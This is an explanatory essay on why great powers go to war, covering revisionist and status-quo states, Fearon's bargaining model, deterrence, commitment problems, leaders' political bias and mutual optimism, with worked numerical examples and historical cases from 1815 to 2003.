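# Power shifts and the risk of great-power war: revisionist and status-quo states in the age of AI

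## What are revisionist and status-quo states, and why is war between them a puzzle?

Great powers are states so strong that only another great power can defeat them. Wars between them, above all the two world wars, have been the most destructive in modern history. Scholars of international relations explain these wars mainly by changes in relative power or by what states want. As one state grows and another falls behind, the arrangement between them no longer matches their strength. States also differ in their aims. A revisionist state wants to change the existing rules or the distribution of territory or influence, and would consider using force to do so. A status-quo state would rather keep the existing arrangement than fight for more, even when it could win. A power shift or a revisionist aim makes it easy to see why two states would quarrel. It is much harder to explain why they would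 go to war, since war does both sides great harm and they could have reached a settlement beforehand and kept what the fighting destroys.

### Strength and aims

*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes the American journalist Walter Lippmann's test of a great power, which is that only a great power can resist or defeat another. In 1815, the European states that met this test were Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France.

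A state's relative power is its ability to win a war against a particular rival, and a power shift is a change in this ability over time. Japan's power relative to Russia grew in the decade before their war of 1904–05, as reforms, training and investment built up an army that few outsiders had seen fight. The political scientist James Fearon recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia was almost certain to win, whereas the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about even odds, provided that it attacked at once. Japan won. Governments have to estimate relative power, and their estimates can differ widely.

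A state's aims are even harder to identify. Here they mean the aims of the people who decide on its wars, and Schweller distinguishes status-quo from revisionist states by whether those people are ready to use force for gain. A status-quo state may hope to extend its influence, but it does not fight for more than its own security because it would lose more in a war than it could gain. A revisionist state values what it covets more than what it has, and it would gain more from conquest than it would lose. The great powers of 1815, weary after the Napoleonic Wars, were status-quo states. They accepted the peace settlement and managed the continent jointly, in what historians call the Concert of Europe, until the Crimean War of the 1850s. By then, on Schweller's reading, a revived France no longer accepted its place. Germany under Hitler was an extreme revisionist state. In August 1939, Hitler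 told his commanders, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain".

A state's goals are distinct from its capabilities. Schweller compares how much each state would sacrifice to gain something new (x) with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has (y), and places it on a line by the difference x − y. At the negative end are "lions", satisfied great powers that will sacrifice a lot to keep what they have but little to add to it. At the positive end are "wolves", which will risk their own survival to expand. In between are "lambs", which will sacrifice little for either purpose, and "jackals", which will defend their possessions but sacrifice even more to enlarge them, though they like to do so with little sacrifice by following a stronger state.

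Hungary in 1938 was a revisionist state, but it was weak and had little prospect of redrawing its borders alone. German and Italian pressure on Czechoslovakia won it a broad strip of southern Slovakia and Ruthenia that autumn, and it received the rest of Ruthenia in March 1939, when Germany broke up what remained of Czechoslovakia. In return, Hungary aligned its foreign policy with Germany's. The powers of 1815, by contrast, were strong and content with the existing order.

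Schweller's line has a weakness, because the difference x − y can be the same for a state that would pay almost nothing for either purpose and for one that would pay enormously for both. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, raise another objection: the line gives no hint of what the state is dissatisfied with. They separate discontent with the distribution of military power from discontent with the rest of the international order, meaning its rules, institutions, alliances and ranks. That yields four types:

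| | Accepts the distribution of power | Wants to change the distribution of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the order** | Status-quo | Positionalist |
| **Wants to change the order** | Reformist | Revolutionary |

The scheme allows for the strongest state to be revisionist, which many theories rule out. Theorists tend to assume that the strongest state will defend the rules, because it usually wrote them, and that the challenger will be a rising power. But Cooley and colleagues argue that the George W. Bush administration set out to revise parts of the international order while preserving American predominance. Seeking more weapons does not by itself make a state revisionist, since it may be arming to protect existing borders.

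Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont go further and argue that conduct is revisionist only relative to some conception of what the order is. If they are right, two governments could disagree about which of them is the revisionist without either lying. Much of modern theory avoids these difficulties by assuming that every state has the same aims. Rynning and Ringsmose, in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, argue that modern realists, who explain world politics by competition for power, tend to treat states as either all status-quo or all revisionist, and so struggle to explain why orders change.

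For the study of war, the narrow definition is enough because it depends only on whether a state would fight to change the status quo. A rival can seldom observe this directly, but we can suppose for now that both sides know each other's aims and strength exactly.

### The bargaining range

Fearon showed that a revisionist state and a status-quo state should reach a deal even when the revisionist is strong, its threat is credible, and the status-quo state has something to lose. His argument needs only a little arithmetic.

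Two states, A and B, dispute a good worth 1, which might be a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, win or lose. Both costs are shares of the good's value, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if the fighting would do it little damage. The value of war to each side is then:

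A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

A prefers a settlement to war when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_B. Both conditions hold for every division in between:

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war has any cost. A change in p moves the range along the scale without narrowing it, except where the range is cut off at 0 or 1. In the model, equal rivals and very unequal ones therefore both have deals available, which casts doubt on the familiar idea that a particular balance of power in itself makes war more likely.

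Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These add up to 0.8 because fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than war. Now suppose A starts with a share of 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from war.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
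|---|---|---|---|
| Existing division | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| War (expected value) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Revised division | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

A's threat to fight is credible, because A would do better in a war than under the existing division. But B would far rather give up 0.10 than fight, and A would rather have 0.55 in peace than fight a war with an expected value of 0.50. The existing division therefore cannot last, but there is still no reason for a war. How the two states divide the gain from avoiding war depends on who makes the final offer. In Fearon's model, A seizes a share and B must either fight or acquiesce, so A can take as much as 0.7. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses a closely related model in which B makes the offer, so B would offer A only 0.5.

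Powell calls a state "dissatisfied" when it prefers war to the existing division. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "revisionist" because it depends on a state's strength as well as its desires. If p had been 0.5, war would have been worth 0.4 to A, and A would have accepted its existing share of 0.45. An increase of 0.1 in p is enough to make A willing to fight to change the status quo, even though its desires are the same.

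A strong state can also be satisfied with the status quo, and a weak state can be revisionist. Schweller's lion, for example, might have a 0.9 chance of victory but a cost of war of 0.6, because it hardly wants the prize. It values war at 0.3, so it has no reason to fight if it already holds a share of 0.45. A weak revisionist might have only a 0.3 chance of victory but a cost of just 0.05. It values war at 0.25, so its threat to fight is credible if it holds a share of 0.2.

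Fearon finds war puzzling because it is wasteful. He doesn't dispute historians' finding that leaders often went to war because they considered it a worthwhile gamble. In the example, war is worthwhile for A compared with doing nothing. That explains why A is willing to threaten war, but not why the two sides fail to agree on one of the divisions that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon makes the same objection to the standard appeal to anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Anarchy means that nothing prevents a state from using force, but it doesn't explain why two states would fight over something when they could divide it in a less destructive way.

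### Deterrence in the same terms

Instead of conceding, B can try to deter A by making war less attractive to it. *What Deters and Why* (2018), from the American research institute RAND, describes two kinds of deterrence, a distinction that goes back to the strategist Glenn Snyder in the 1950s. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, usually by keeping forces where the attack would come. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with losses that outweigh its gains, even if the attack itself succeeds.

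American troops in South Korea deter by denial to the extent that they strengthen the local defence, but their presence also carries the threat of a larger war. The RAND researchers find that few real arrangements are purely denial or purely punishment. The purest case of punishment is the American nuclear force of the Cold War, which could do little to stop Soviet missiles from landing. It relied instead on its ability to survive an attack and retaliate, known as a second-strike capability.

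Denial and punishment change different terms of the model. Denial lowers p. If B's defences reduce A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.5, war is worth 0.4 to A, less than the 0.45 A already has. Punishment raises c_A. If p stays at 0.6, an increase in c_A from 0.1 to 0.2 also makes war worth 0.4 to A. Denial shifts the whole bargaining range in B's favour, to between 0.4 and 0.6, while punishment lowers only the bottom end, so the range runs from 0.4 to 0.7.

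Some classic theorists thought deterrence by denial was more persuasive than deterrence by punishment, because an attacker can see defences but has to guess at the will to retaliate. Both kinds of deterrence assume an attacker who compares war with a tolerable peace. The RAND researchers conclude that deterrence fails as often through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism, and a threat that makes a state more afraid may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

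### Why the deal can fail

Fearon accepts two answers to the puzzle as both logically sound and plausible in practice.

The first is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve but its rival does not, together with the incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose p is still 0.6 and A's cost of war is still 0.1, but A does not know whether B's cost is 0.1 or 0.3. B will tolerate A's taking up to 0.7 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. A can therefore take 0.7 safely, or try to take 0.9 and end up in a war worth 0.5 to it if B's cost turns out to be low. Trying for 0.9 is the better choice whenever A thinks B's cost is more likely to be high than low, so a rational government could accept a risk of war of almost one in two. The two states in this example agree about who would probably win, but private information can also lead to war by making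 both sides optimistic about their chances.

A cannot learn B's costs of fighting by asking, because B would claim they were low in either case. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government can do something that a less determined one would not, such as mobilising its army, but Fearon points out that such signals work because they create a real danger of war.

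Powell doubts that uncertainty fully explains war. If a lack of information were the only obstacle to peace, a state that learned what concessions its rival would accept would always make them, however large, because conceding would be better than fighting. He thinks this explanation gives a strange history of 1939. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's ambitions throughout the 1930s, and this mattered a great deal, but war came as the uncertainty was lifting. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. The explanation might still hold if Germany was the uncertain side, since Hitler may have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland after it had yielded over Czechoslovakia. Powell grants that this fits the summer and autumn of 1939, but it does not fit the summer of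 1940, when Germany launched an all-out air offensive against Britain, whose resolve was no longer in much doubt.

That leaves the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Both expect the breach because no authority above them can enforce the deal. This problem can lead to two kinds of war, which people often confuse.

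A state starts a preemptive war because it believes that the other side is about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes this from preventive war by its aim, which is to gain the advantage of moving first. That advantage can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, with costs still at 0.1 each. A will now refrain from attacking only if its share is more than 0.65, and B only if A's share is less than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. In general, this happens when the increase in A's chances from striking first rather than second, here 0.30, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, here 0.20. Both would still be better off with a split at 0.6 than with a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but neither could trust the other not to strike first.

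Fearon doubts that such an extreme case has occurred often. Even in July 1914, the most obvious candidate, he finds that concern about first-strike advantages arose only late in the crisis. European leaders exaggerated the benefits of striking first, but the political drawbacks of appearing to be the aggressor weighed against doing so until the end. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range, making war from other causes more likely.

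A state starts a preventive war because it would rather fight now than fight or concede later from a weaker position. It may do so even when an attack is neither imminent nor likely. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States had no reason to expect Iraq to invade its territory. In Fearon's account, it fought to keep Iraq from gaining enough control over the oil supply, through Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia, to dictate terms for years. Iraq could have promised never to use that leverage, but it could not have made the promise binding. A shift in power leads to preventive war only if it is large relative to the costs of war.

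### What the model assumes

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker who bears the costs of its choices. His model therefore excludes leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs, though he says such cases are very important in practice. He also treats war as a single lottery in which the winner takes everything. Actual wars can stop halfway, and the belligerents learn about each other as they fight. Powell cites a count of 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, of which 13 lasted three years or more. A single-lottery model can help explain why such wars began, but it can't explain why they continued.

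Fearon also assumes that leaders would prefer a certain half of the prize to an even chance of getting all or none of it, or would at least be indifferent. He names Hitler as a possible exception. Schweller defines his wolves, the most dangerous revisionists, by their willingness to run enormous risks, so the assumption fits them worst.

Finally, the good has to be divisible. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between them. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle be a third explanation for war, but he doubted that they explained much, because states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to make up the difference. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell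 goes further. He argues that war over an indivisible prize amounts to a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the fighting. They don't because nothing binds the loser to accept the draw, which makes the indivisible stake a commitment problem. The same reasoning applies to leaders who love risk, since they too would prefer a lottery that doesn't destroy their armies.

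## Do states go to war only over goals that merit the cost?

Whether states go to war only over goals that merit the losses depends on when we judge the war and whose interests we consider. Leaders may expect a war to be worthwhile when they start it and regret it once it is over. A war may also be worthwhile for the leaders but not for their country. In April 1982, Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands, expecting that Britain would not fight to get them back. Britain retook the islands within three months, and the head of the junta lost office days later. The invasion seemed worthwhile to the men who ordered it, but in hindsight it was not, least of all for the conscripts who died in the war.

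### What leaders expect beforehand

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave the leaders' calculation a mathematical form in *The War Trap* (1981). As Fearon summarises the argument, war can be rational for a state when its expected utility, meaning the expected benefits less the expected costs, is greater than the expected utility of remaining at peace. In a simplified form, a state fights if

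p × V − C > N

Here p is the chance of winning, V is the value of the goal, C is the cost of fighting, and N is what the state expects to have if it does not fight. All four are the leaders' own estimates, and defeat is worth nothing. Suppose the leaders value a goal at 100, give themselves a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and put the cost of fighting at 20. War is then worth 40 to them, so they will fight if they expect to have less than 40 without it. A more valuable goal can make up for poor odds. With a 30 per cent chance and the same cost, a goal worth 200 would also make war worth 40.

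N is a forecast, so it may be very different from what the state has today. Leaders who fear the future can find war attractive even when it looks senseless compared with their present situation.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the standard example. Japan had been fighting a large war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington organised an oil embargo. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow writes in *The Past and Future of War* (2010) that Japan's leaders grew increasingly desperate, and that many thought they had to fight before it was too late. Several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war against a country with a far larger economy.

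Invented numbers show how such a decision can satisfy the rule. Suppose Japan's leaders valued a victory that secured their empire at 100 and a defeat at 0, gave themselves a one-in-four chance of winning, and put the losses from fighting at 10. War would then be worth 15. If they expected the embargo to leave the fleet without fuel and force them out of China, and they valued that outcome at 5, war was the better choice. Attacking would have been absurd if they could have kept their pre-embargo position and valued it at 50, but that position was no longer available.

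The result in this example depends on the value of 5. Japan could have survived as an independent country without its conquests in China, and a different government might have thought that outcome tolerable. Lebow also points out that Japan created the dilemma itself, since there would have been no embargo if it had not invaded China in pursuit of hegemony in Asia. The rule takes such valuations as given, so after any war an observer can make the decision look rational by choosing a low enough value of N. To test the rule, we need separate evidence of what the leaders expected, such as records of their deliberations.

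Even with that evidence, the rule explains only part of why a war happens. It can show why Japan's leaders were willing to attack, but it cannot explain why Japan and the United States, which negotiated until late November 1941, failed to find terms within Fearon's bargaining range.

Leaders may also not weigh the goal against the cost at all. *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) covers 88 wars and interventions, which Lebow considers close to all the significant uses of force between states since 1945. He finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In his account, information that would have corrected the mistake was often available, but leaders ignored it and made no real estimate of costs and gains. He attributes this partly to anxiety. Leaders who believe that only force can get them out of a strategic or domestic threat badly need to believe it will work, so they seek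 encouragement and discount warnings.

Some of these misjudgments are obvious only because we know how the wars ended, as Lebow acknowledges. The cases are also weak evidence about wars between great powers, since all but seven took place in what people used to call the Third World, as the political scientist John Mueller notes in an endorsement printed by Cambridge University Press. Still, if Lebow is even roughly right, many leaders believed war would be worth it without having worked out what it would cost, so it is too generous to describe leaders as weighing costs against benefits.

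### What the war turns out to be worth

In hindsight, most wars were not worth fighting for the states that started them. Lebow reports that states that started wars since 1648 achieved their political goals in only about a quarter of them.

Military victory is a poor guide to whether a state achieved its political goals. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel, but Israel suffered such heavy losses that the war helped bring about what President Sadat wanted, a peace treaty and the return of the Sinai Peninsula. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 and then faced an insurgency that, in Lebow's judgment, turned a military victory into a political defeat.

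A low success rate does not prove that the decisions were irrational. A 40 per cent chance of a prize worth three times the stake is a good gamble, and it fails more often than it succeeds. But the failures follow a pattern that bad luck would not produce. In *War Aims and War Outcomes*, Sullivan (2007) argues that very strong states often fail to achieve even limited aims against much weaker opponents because some aims depend more on resolve than on strength. A strong state that wants to seize territory or overthrow a government can do so by force, whatever the other side wants. If it wants a government to change its policy, or a population to accept a new regime, it needs the target to comply. Success then depends on how much the target is willing to suffer, which is hard to know in advance. Strong states are therefore more likely to underestimate what this kind of aim will require.

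In the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan uses Iraq to illustrate the difference between goals a state can achieve by brute force and goals that require others to cooperate. American forces quickly drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Ending the sectarian violence that followed and building support for a new government required Iraqis' cooperation and proved much harder.

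Her figures for military interventions by major powers, which appear in the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, show a large gap:

| Type of objective | Average length | Main objective achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

Sullivan and Michael Koch later examined 126 uses of force by great powers since the Second World War. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, these powers nearly always succeeded when they wanted to overthrow a government or defend an ally, but succeeded less than a third of the time when they wanted to impose political change. The exact rates depend on how one defines success, and states may try to impose political change mostly in places where any policy would struggle. Neither study measures whether the objectives states achieved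 were worth going to war for, so the 75 per cent is an upper limit on the share of wars that were worth fighting.

### When the leader gains and the country pays

In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli drop Fearon's assumption that whoever decides on a war also bears its costs. They define a leader's political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with B = 1 faces the same trade-off as the country. A ruler who would keep much of the plunder, or win personal glory while others died, has a B above 1. A politician who would lose office after a defeat might have a B below 1.

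In the model, war destroys a fraction c of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction g of the loser's. If W is wealth and p is the chance of winning, a leader wants war when

B × p × g × W(rival) > [c + (1 − p) × g] × W(own)

The left side is the expected gain, weighted by the leader's bias. The right side is the expected loss, which includes the destruction and the risk of handing over wealth after a defeat.

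Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 4 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 20 per cent of the loser's. On average, each country would gain 10 and lose 14, so an unbiased leader would stay at peace. A leader with B = 3 triples the gain to 30, still counts the loss as 14, and wants to fight.

The rival could try to buy peace. War would leave it 4 worse off on average, so if its own leader is unbiased, it will pay up to 4. The biased leader values the war at 30 − 14 = 16 and counts each unit of payment three times, as he does plunder, so he will accept no less than 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3. No payment satisfies both, so they fight, even though each knows the exact odds and costs and they could make a binding agreement. If war destroyed 10 per cent of each country's wealth instead, the biased leader would accept 3.3 and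 the rival would pay up to 10, so they could settle.

Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if they can make the agreement binding. Their model can explain why a weak country sometimes attacks a strong one, since a biased leader will accept worse odds. They suggest democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies because autocrats, if they are more biased, enter more wars they are likely to lose. This explanation fits the record, but others would too, and Jackson and Morelli do not measure any real leader's bias.

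One of their results is that citizens may themselves benefit from choosing a leader who is known to be eager for war, because such a leader can extract larger payments from other countries. When two countries both choose their leaders with this in mind, at least one picks a leader biased toward war. That bias helps the country as long as the rival pays, but harms it if the rival is stronger or more stubborn than the citizens assumed.

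Leaders' own prospects after a war can also bias their decisions. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), argues that rulers of partly repressive regimes can expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat would hardly be worse for them, so they keep gambling on victory, as he thinks Germany's leaders did in the First World War. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans apply similar reasoning to the start of wars in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), using more than eighty years of data. A leader who expects to leave office through an election has much to lose from a war and little to gain, but one who fears a coup or a revolution may have little to lose. In the expected-utility rule, N is low for that leader, although it may be acceptable for the country.

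A war can therefore satisfy the rule for the person who decides on it and still be a bad bargain for everyone else.

### What states have fought for

So far V could stand for anything that leaders value. Lebow tried to find out what leaders have gone to war for in practice. He compiled a list of 94 wars since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one great power or rising power. He used histories and some primary sources to judge who started each war and why. Some wars had more than one motive, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

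| Motive | What Lebow includes | Wars | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Improving the state's rank among other states | 62 | 66% |
| Security | Protecting territory, independence or the regime | 19 | 20% |
| Revenge | Usually regaining territory lost in an earlier war | 11 | 12% |
| Interest | Increasing wealth | 8 | 9% |
| Other | Domestic politics, unauthorised attacks, colonial rebellions and some of Hitler's wars | 7 | 7% |

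Lebow finds that very few wars were started for material gain, and most of those date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when rulers believed that the world's wealth was fixed. His count may understate the importance of security, because it includes only the motives of states that started wars, and the states they attacked were usually fighting for their security.

The coding is open to serious criticism. In a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Why Nations Fight*, the book Lebow based on these data, Eric Moody of the US Air Force Academy doubts that anyone can establish from secondary sources why leaders chose war centuries ago. He also questions Lebow's decision not to test for statistical significance, which Lebow defends by saying that he included every relevant war. Christopher Coker is much more favourable in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2011), but he describes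 standing as a primary "or at least secondary" motive in the 62 wars, a weaker claim than that it caused them. Lebow's article also gives inconsistent totals, with 107 initiators in one place and 120 in another.

The larger problem is that Lebow was testing his own theory. He says he guarded against bias by favouring other motives wherever he could. He gave security and standing equal weight in the First World War, for instance, although he believes standing mattered more. That war also shows how uncertain any such coding must be. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War* that historians still disagree over whether Germany acted from fear or from a desire to expand. Many conquests brought a ruler both wealth and glory, and the documents may not show which he wanted more.

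I would not rely on the exact ranking, but the low figure for wealth would survive a lot of error.

Even if a third of the wars that Lebow attributes to standing were really about wealth, standing would still account for about 41 wars and wealth for about 29.

The expected-utility rule can account for wars over standing, because leaders may value prestige as highly as oil or land. But the rule subtracts the cost of a war from the value of the goal, as if the two were independent. Lebow argues that a state wins honour by facing danger, so the cost is part of what gives the goal its value. In 1914, by his account, the Austrian chief of staff and his allies wanted war with Serbia whatever the consequences. In the autumn of 1918, Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff argued for a last battle on German soil to save the country's honour, though they did not expect to win it. Baliga and Sjöström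 cite the economist Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology may also leave no settlement that both sides could accept.

### Military advantage without a goal

The claim is defensible only in a weaker form, that leaders start a war when they prefer it, by their own values and estimates, to what they expect without it. They may have estimated the cost carelessly, the gains may not justify it, and their country might have been better off at peace.

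Even this modest version implies that military superiority is not a reason for war. The rule multiplies the value of the goal by the chance of winning. If the goal is worth 5 and the losses from war are 10, a certain victory still leaves the state 5 worse off, and raising the chance of victory from 90 to 99 per cent adds less than half a unit to the value of fighting. The United States has been able to defeat Canada for well over a century, yet for most of that time war between them has been close to unthinkable. Lebow uses the pair as a benchmark for peaceful relations, with the reservation that Donald Trump has expressed a desire to annex Canada. That desire changed a president's stated goals without changing the balance of forces between the two countries.

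Superiority can reduce the cost of fighting as well as raise the chance of winning. If the war in the example cost 2 instead of 10, a goal worth 5 would justify it. Lebow's data fit this. Of the 21 wars that he says dominant powers started, 12 were against weak states and four were against declining ones, and he thinks such targets appealed to them as a way to display military prowess at little cost. A very strong state still needs a goal, but it may fight for a much smaller one than a state that expects a hard war. But if it wants another people's cooperation, Sullivan's findings suggest that the war will cost more than its leaders expect.

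## Does expecting to win lead states to start wars?

A state that is certain of winning a war often has no need to fight it. In June 1940 the Soviet Union demanded that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia let the Red Army in. All three governments could see that they would lose a war and gave way almost at once, and Moscow annexed their countries in August without fighting one. The Soviet leaders had a goal and could expect an easy victory, so the expected-utility rule's conditions for starting a war were met. Most strong states, like the United States beside Canada, neither attack their weak neighbours nor send them ultimatums.

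Expecting to win is therefore not sufficient for war. It is not strictly necessary either, since some states have attacked enemies they did not think they could defeat.

### Attacking a stronger enemy

On 6 October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut note in *Is War Rational?* that many writers argue President Sadat knew Egypt could not win militarily. He hoped a war would create enough international pressure to get the territory back by bargaining.

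"Winning" can mean defeating the enemy's army, seizing a limited objective and holding it until the fighting stops, or getting better terms in a later negotiation. Egypt's results in its 1973 war with Israel differed on each count. Its troops took a strip of the Suez Canal's east bank, where anti-aircraft missiles on the west bank could protect them. When they advanced beyond that cover a week later, they suffered heavy losses, and by the end of the war Israeli troops had crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, still got the negotiations he wanted.

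Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sadat valued the Sinai at 100 and saw no chance of reconquering it, but an even chance that a limited war would lead to talks that returned it. If he valued the war's losses at 20, the war was worth 30 to him (half of 100, minus 20). If he valued continued deadlock at 10, he would attack even though he expected to lose on the battlefield.

Lindley and Schildkraut respond that Sadat would still have preferred to regain the territory through victory. He surely would have, but preferring victory is different from expecting it. They grant that some leaders may rationally start wars they do not intend to win, but doubt that this is common.

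In *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), the political scientist T. V. Paul studied six decisions by weaker states to fight stronger ones, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941, Egypt's in 1973 and Argentina's in 1982. He argues that a weaker state is more likely to attack if it has a strategy for a short war with limited aims, and more likely still if it has a temporary advantage in offensive weapons, the support of a great power, or an insecure or militaristic group in government. Argentina's rulers expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falklands, so they did not need to believe that they could win a long war.

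Paul selected cases in which weaker states attacked, so his cases show how such attacks can come about but not how often they happen. Lebow reports that weaker parties started a significant share of the wars and interventions since 1945. He also argues that in earlier periods declining powers often attacked great powers to avenge lost territory and standing, as the Ottomans did against Russia in the nineteenth century, and that they almost always lost.

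Nearly all these attackers expected to gain something from the war, but only some expected to defeat the enemy.

### When both sides are optimistic

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, so both sides' estimates matter, not just the attacker's confidence. If both are optimistic, each demands more in negotiations than the other will concede. If they agree about who would win, the weaker side gives way without a fight.

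This idea, known as mutual optimism, fits easily into the bargaining model. In place of the single probability p, let p_A be A's own estimate of its chance of winning and p_B be B's own estimate of its chance. A will then accept no less than p_A − c_A in peace, and B no less than p_B − c_B. No division can satisfy both if these minimum demands add up to more than the whole good:

(p_A − c_A) + (p_B − c_B) > 1

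Rearranging gives

p_A + p_B − 1 > c_A + c_B

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1. It would be zero if the states agreed on the odds. The right side is what they would save by avoiding war. Given these beliefs, war becomes unavoidable when the left side is larger than the right.

Suppose that each side thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 0.1. Each then demands at least 0.6, and together they want 1.2 of a good worth 1. The overlap is 0.4 and the combined cost is only 0.2, so no deal is possible. Other estimates, with the same costs, give different results:

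| A's estimate of its chances | B's estimate of its chances | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Total demanded | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |

Whether two states can settle depends on how much they disagree about their chances of winning, relative to the cost of fighting. If both put their chances at 0.55, both expect to win, but the disagreement is small enough that they can still settle. If A puts its chances at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.4, they cannot agree, even though B expects to lose. If war cost each side 0.25 instead of 0.1, even the two states with estimates of 0.7 could reach a deal, since each would settle for 0.45.

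### Can rational states both stay optimistic?

Private information can give two states different estimates of their chances of winning. But each can also see that the other is willing to fight, which should make it less confident. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that this inference rules out mutual optimism as a cause of war between rational states.

A dice game illustrates this. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide simultaneously whether to bet. If both agree, each pays a small fee to play, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Neither wins anything if they tie. If either declines, there is no bet.

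Alice might reason that Bob is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 6, so she should bet if she has a 4, 5 or 6. Bob might reason in the same way. But Alice knows that Bob will not bet with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to bet, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so he will no longer bet with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so neither player should bet with it. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s tie. Since both players would pay the fee for nothing, neither bets, whatever they roll.

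A good roll corresponds to a favourable secret report on the quality of a state's troops or the reliability of its allies. Each government may have such a report, but when it sees that its rival is also ready to fight, it should suspect that the rival has one too. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war in any crisis where war is wasteful, both sides have to choose it, and both know that it is coming. This still holds if governments make some errors of reasoning, such as ignoring part of the evidence, but other errors can make wars from mutual optimism possible again.

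The argument depends on a rule that either player can prevent the bet by declining. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a state cannot prevent a war this way, because asking for more talks will not stop an attack by a rival that would rather fight than accept what is on offer. They show that if talks could always prevent war, a state satisfied with the status quo would keep talking forever and never concede anything, and its dissatisfied rival, however strong, could do nothing about it.

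In their own model, optimism leads to war through the kind of gamble that A faced earlier, when it did not know B's costs. Here B gambles without knowing A's strength. B makes a dissatisfied A a single offer, thinking that A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. War costs each side 0.1, so a strong A would accept 0.6 or more and a weak A would accept 0.3 or more.

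An offer of 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves B with 0.4. An offer of 0.3 leaves B with 0.7 if A is weak, but with a war worth only 0.2 to it if A is strong. That averages 0.45, so B takes the risk. In general, B makes the low offer when its belief that A is strong falls below

(p_strong − p_weak) ÷ (p_strong − p_weak + c_A + c_B)

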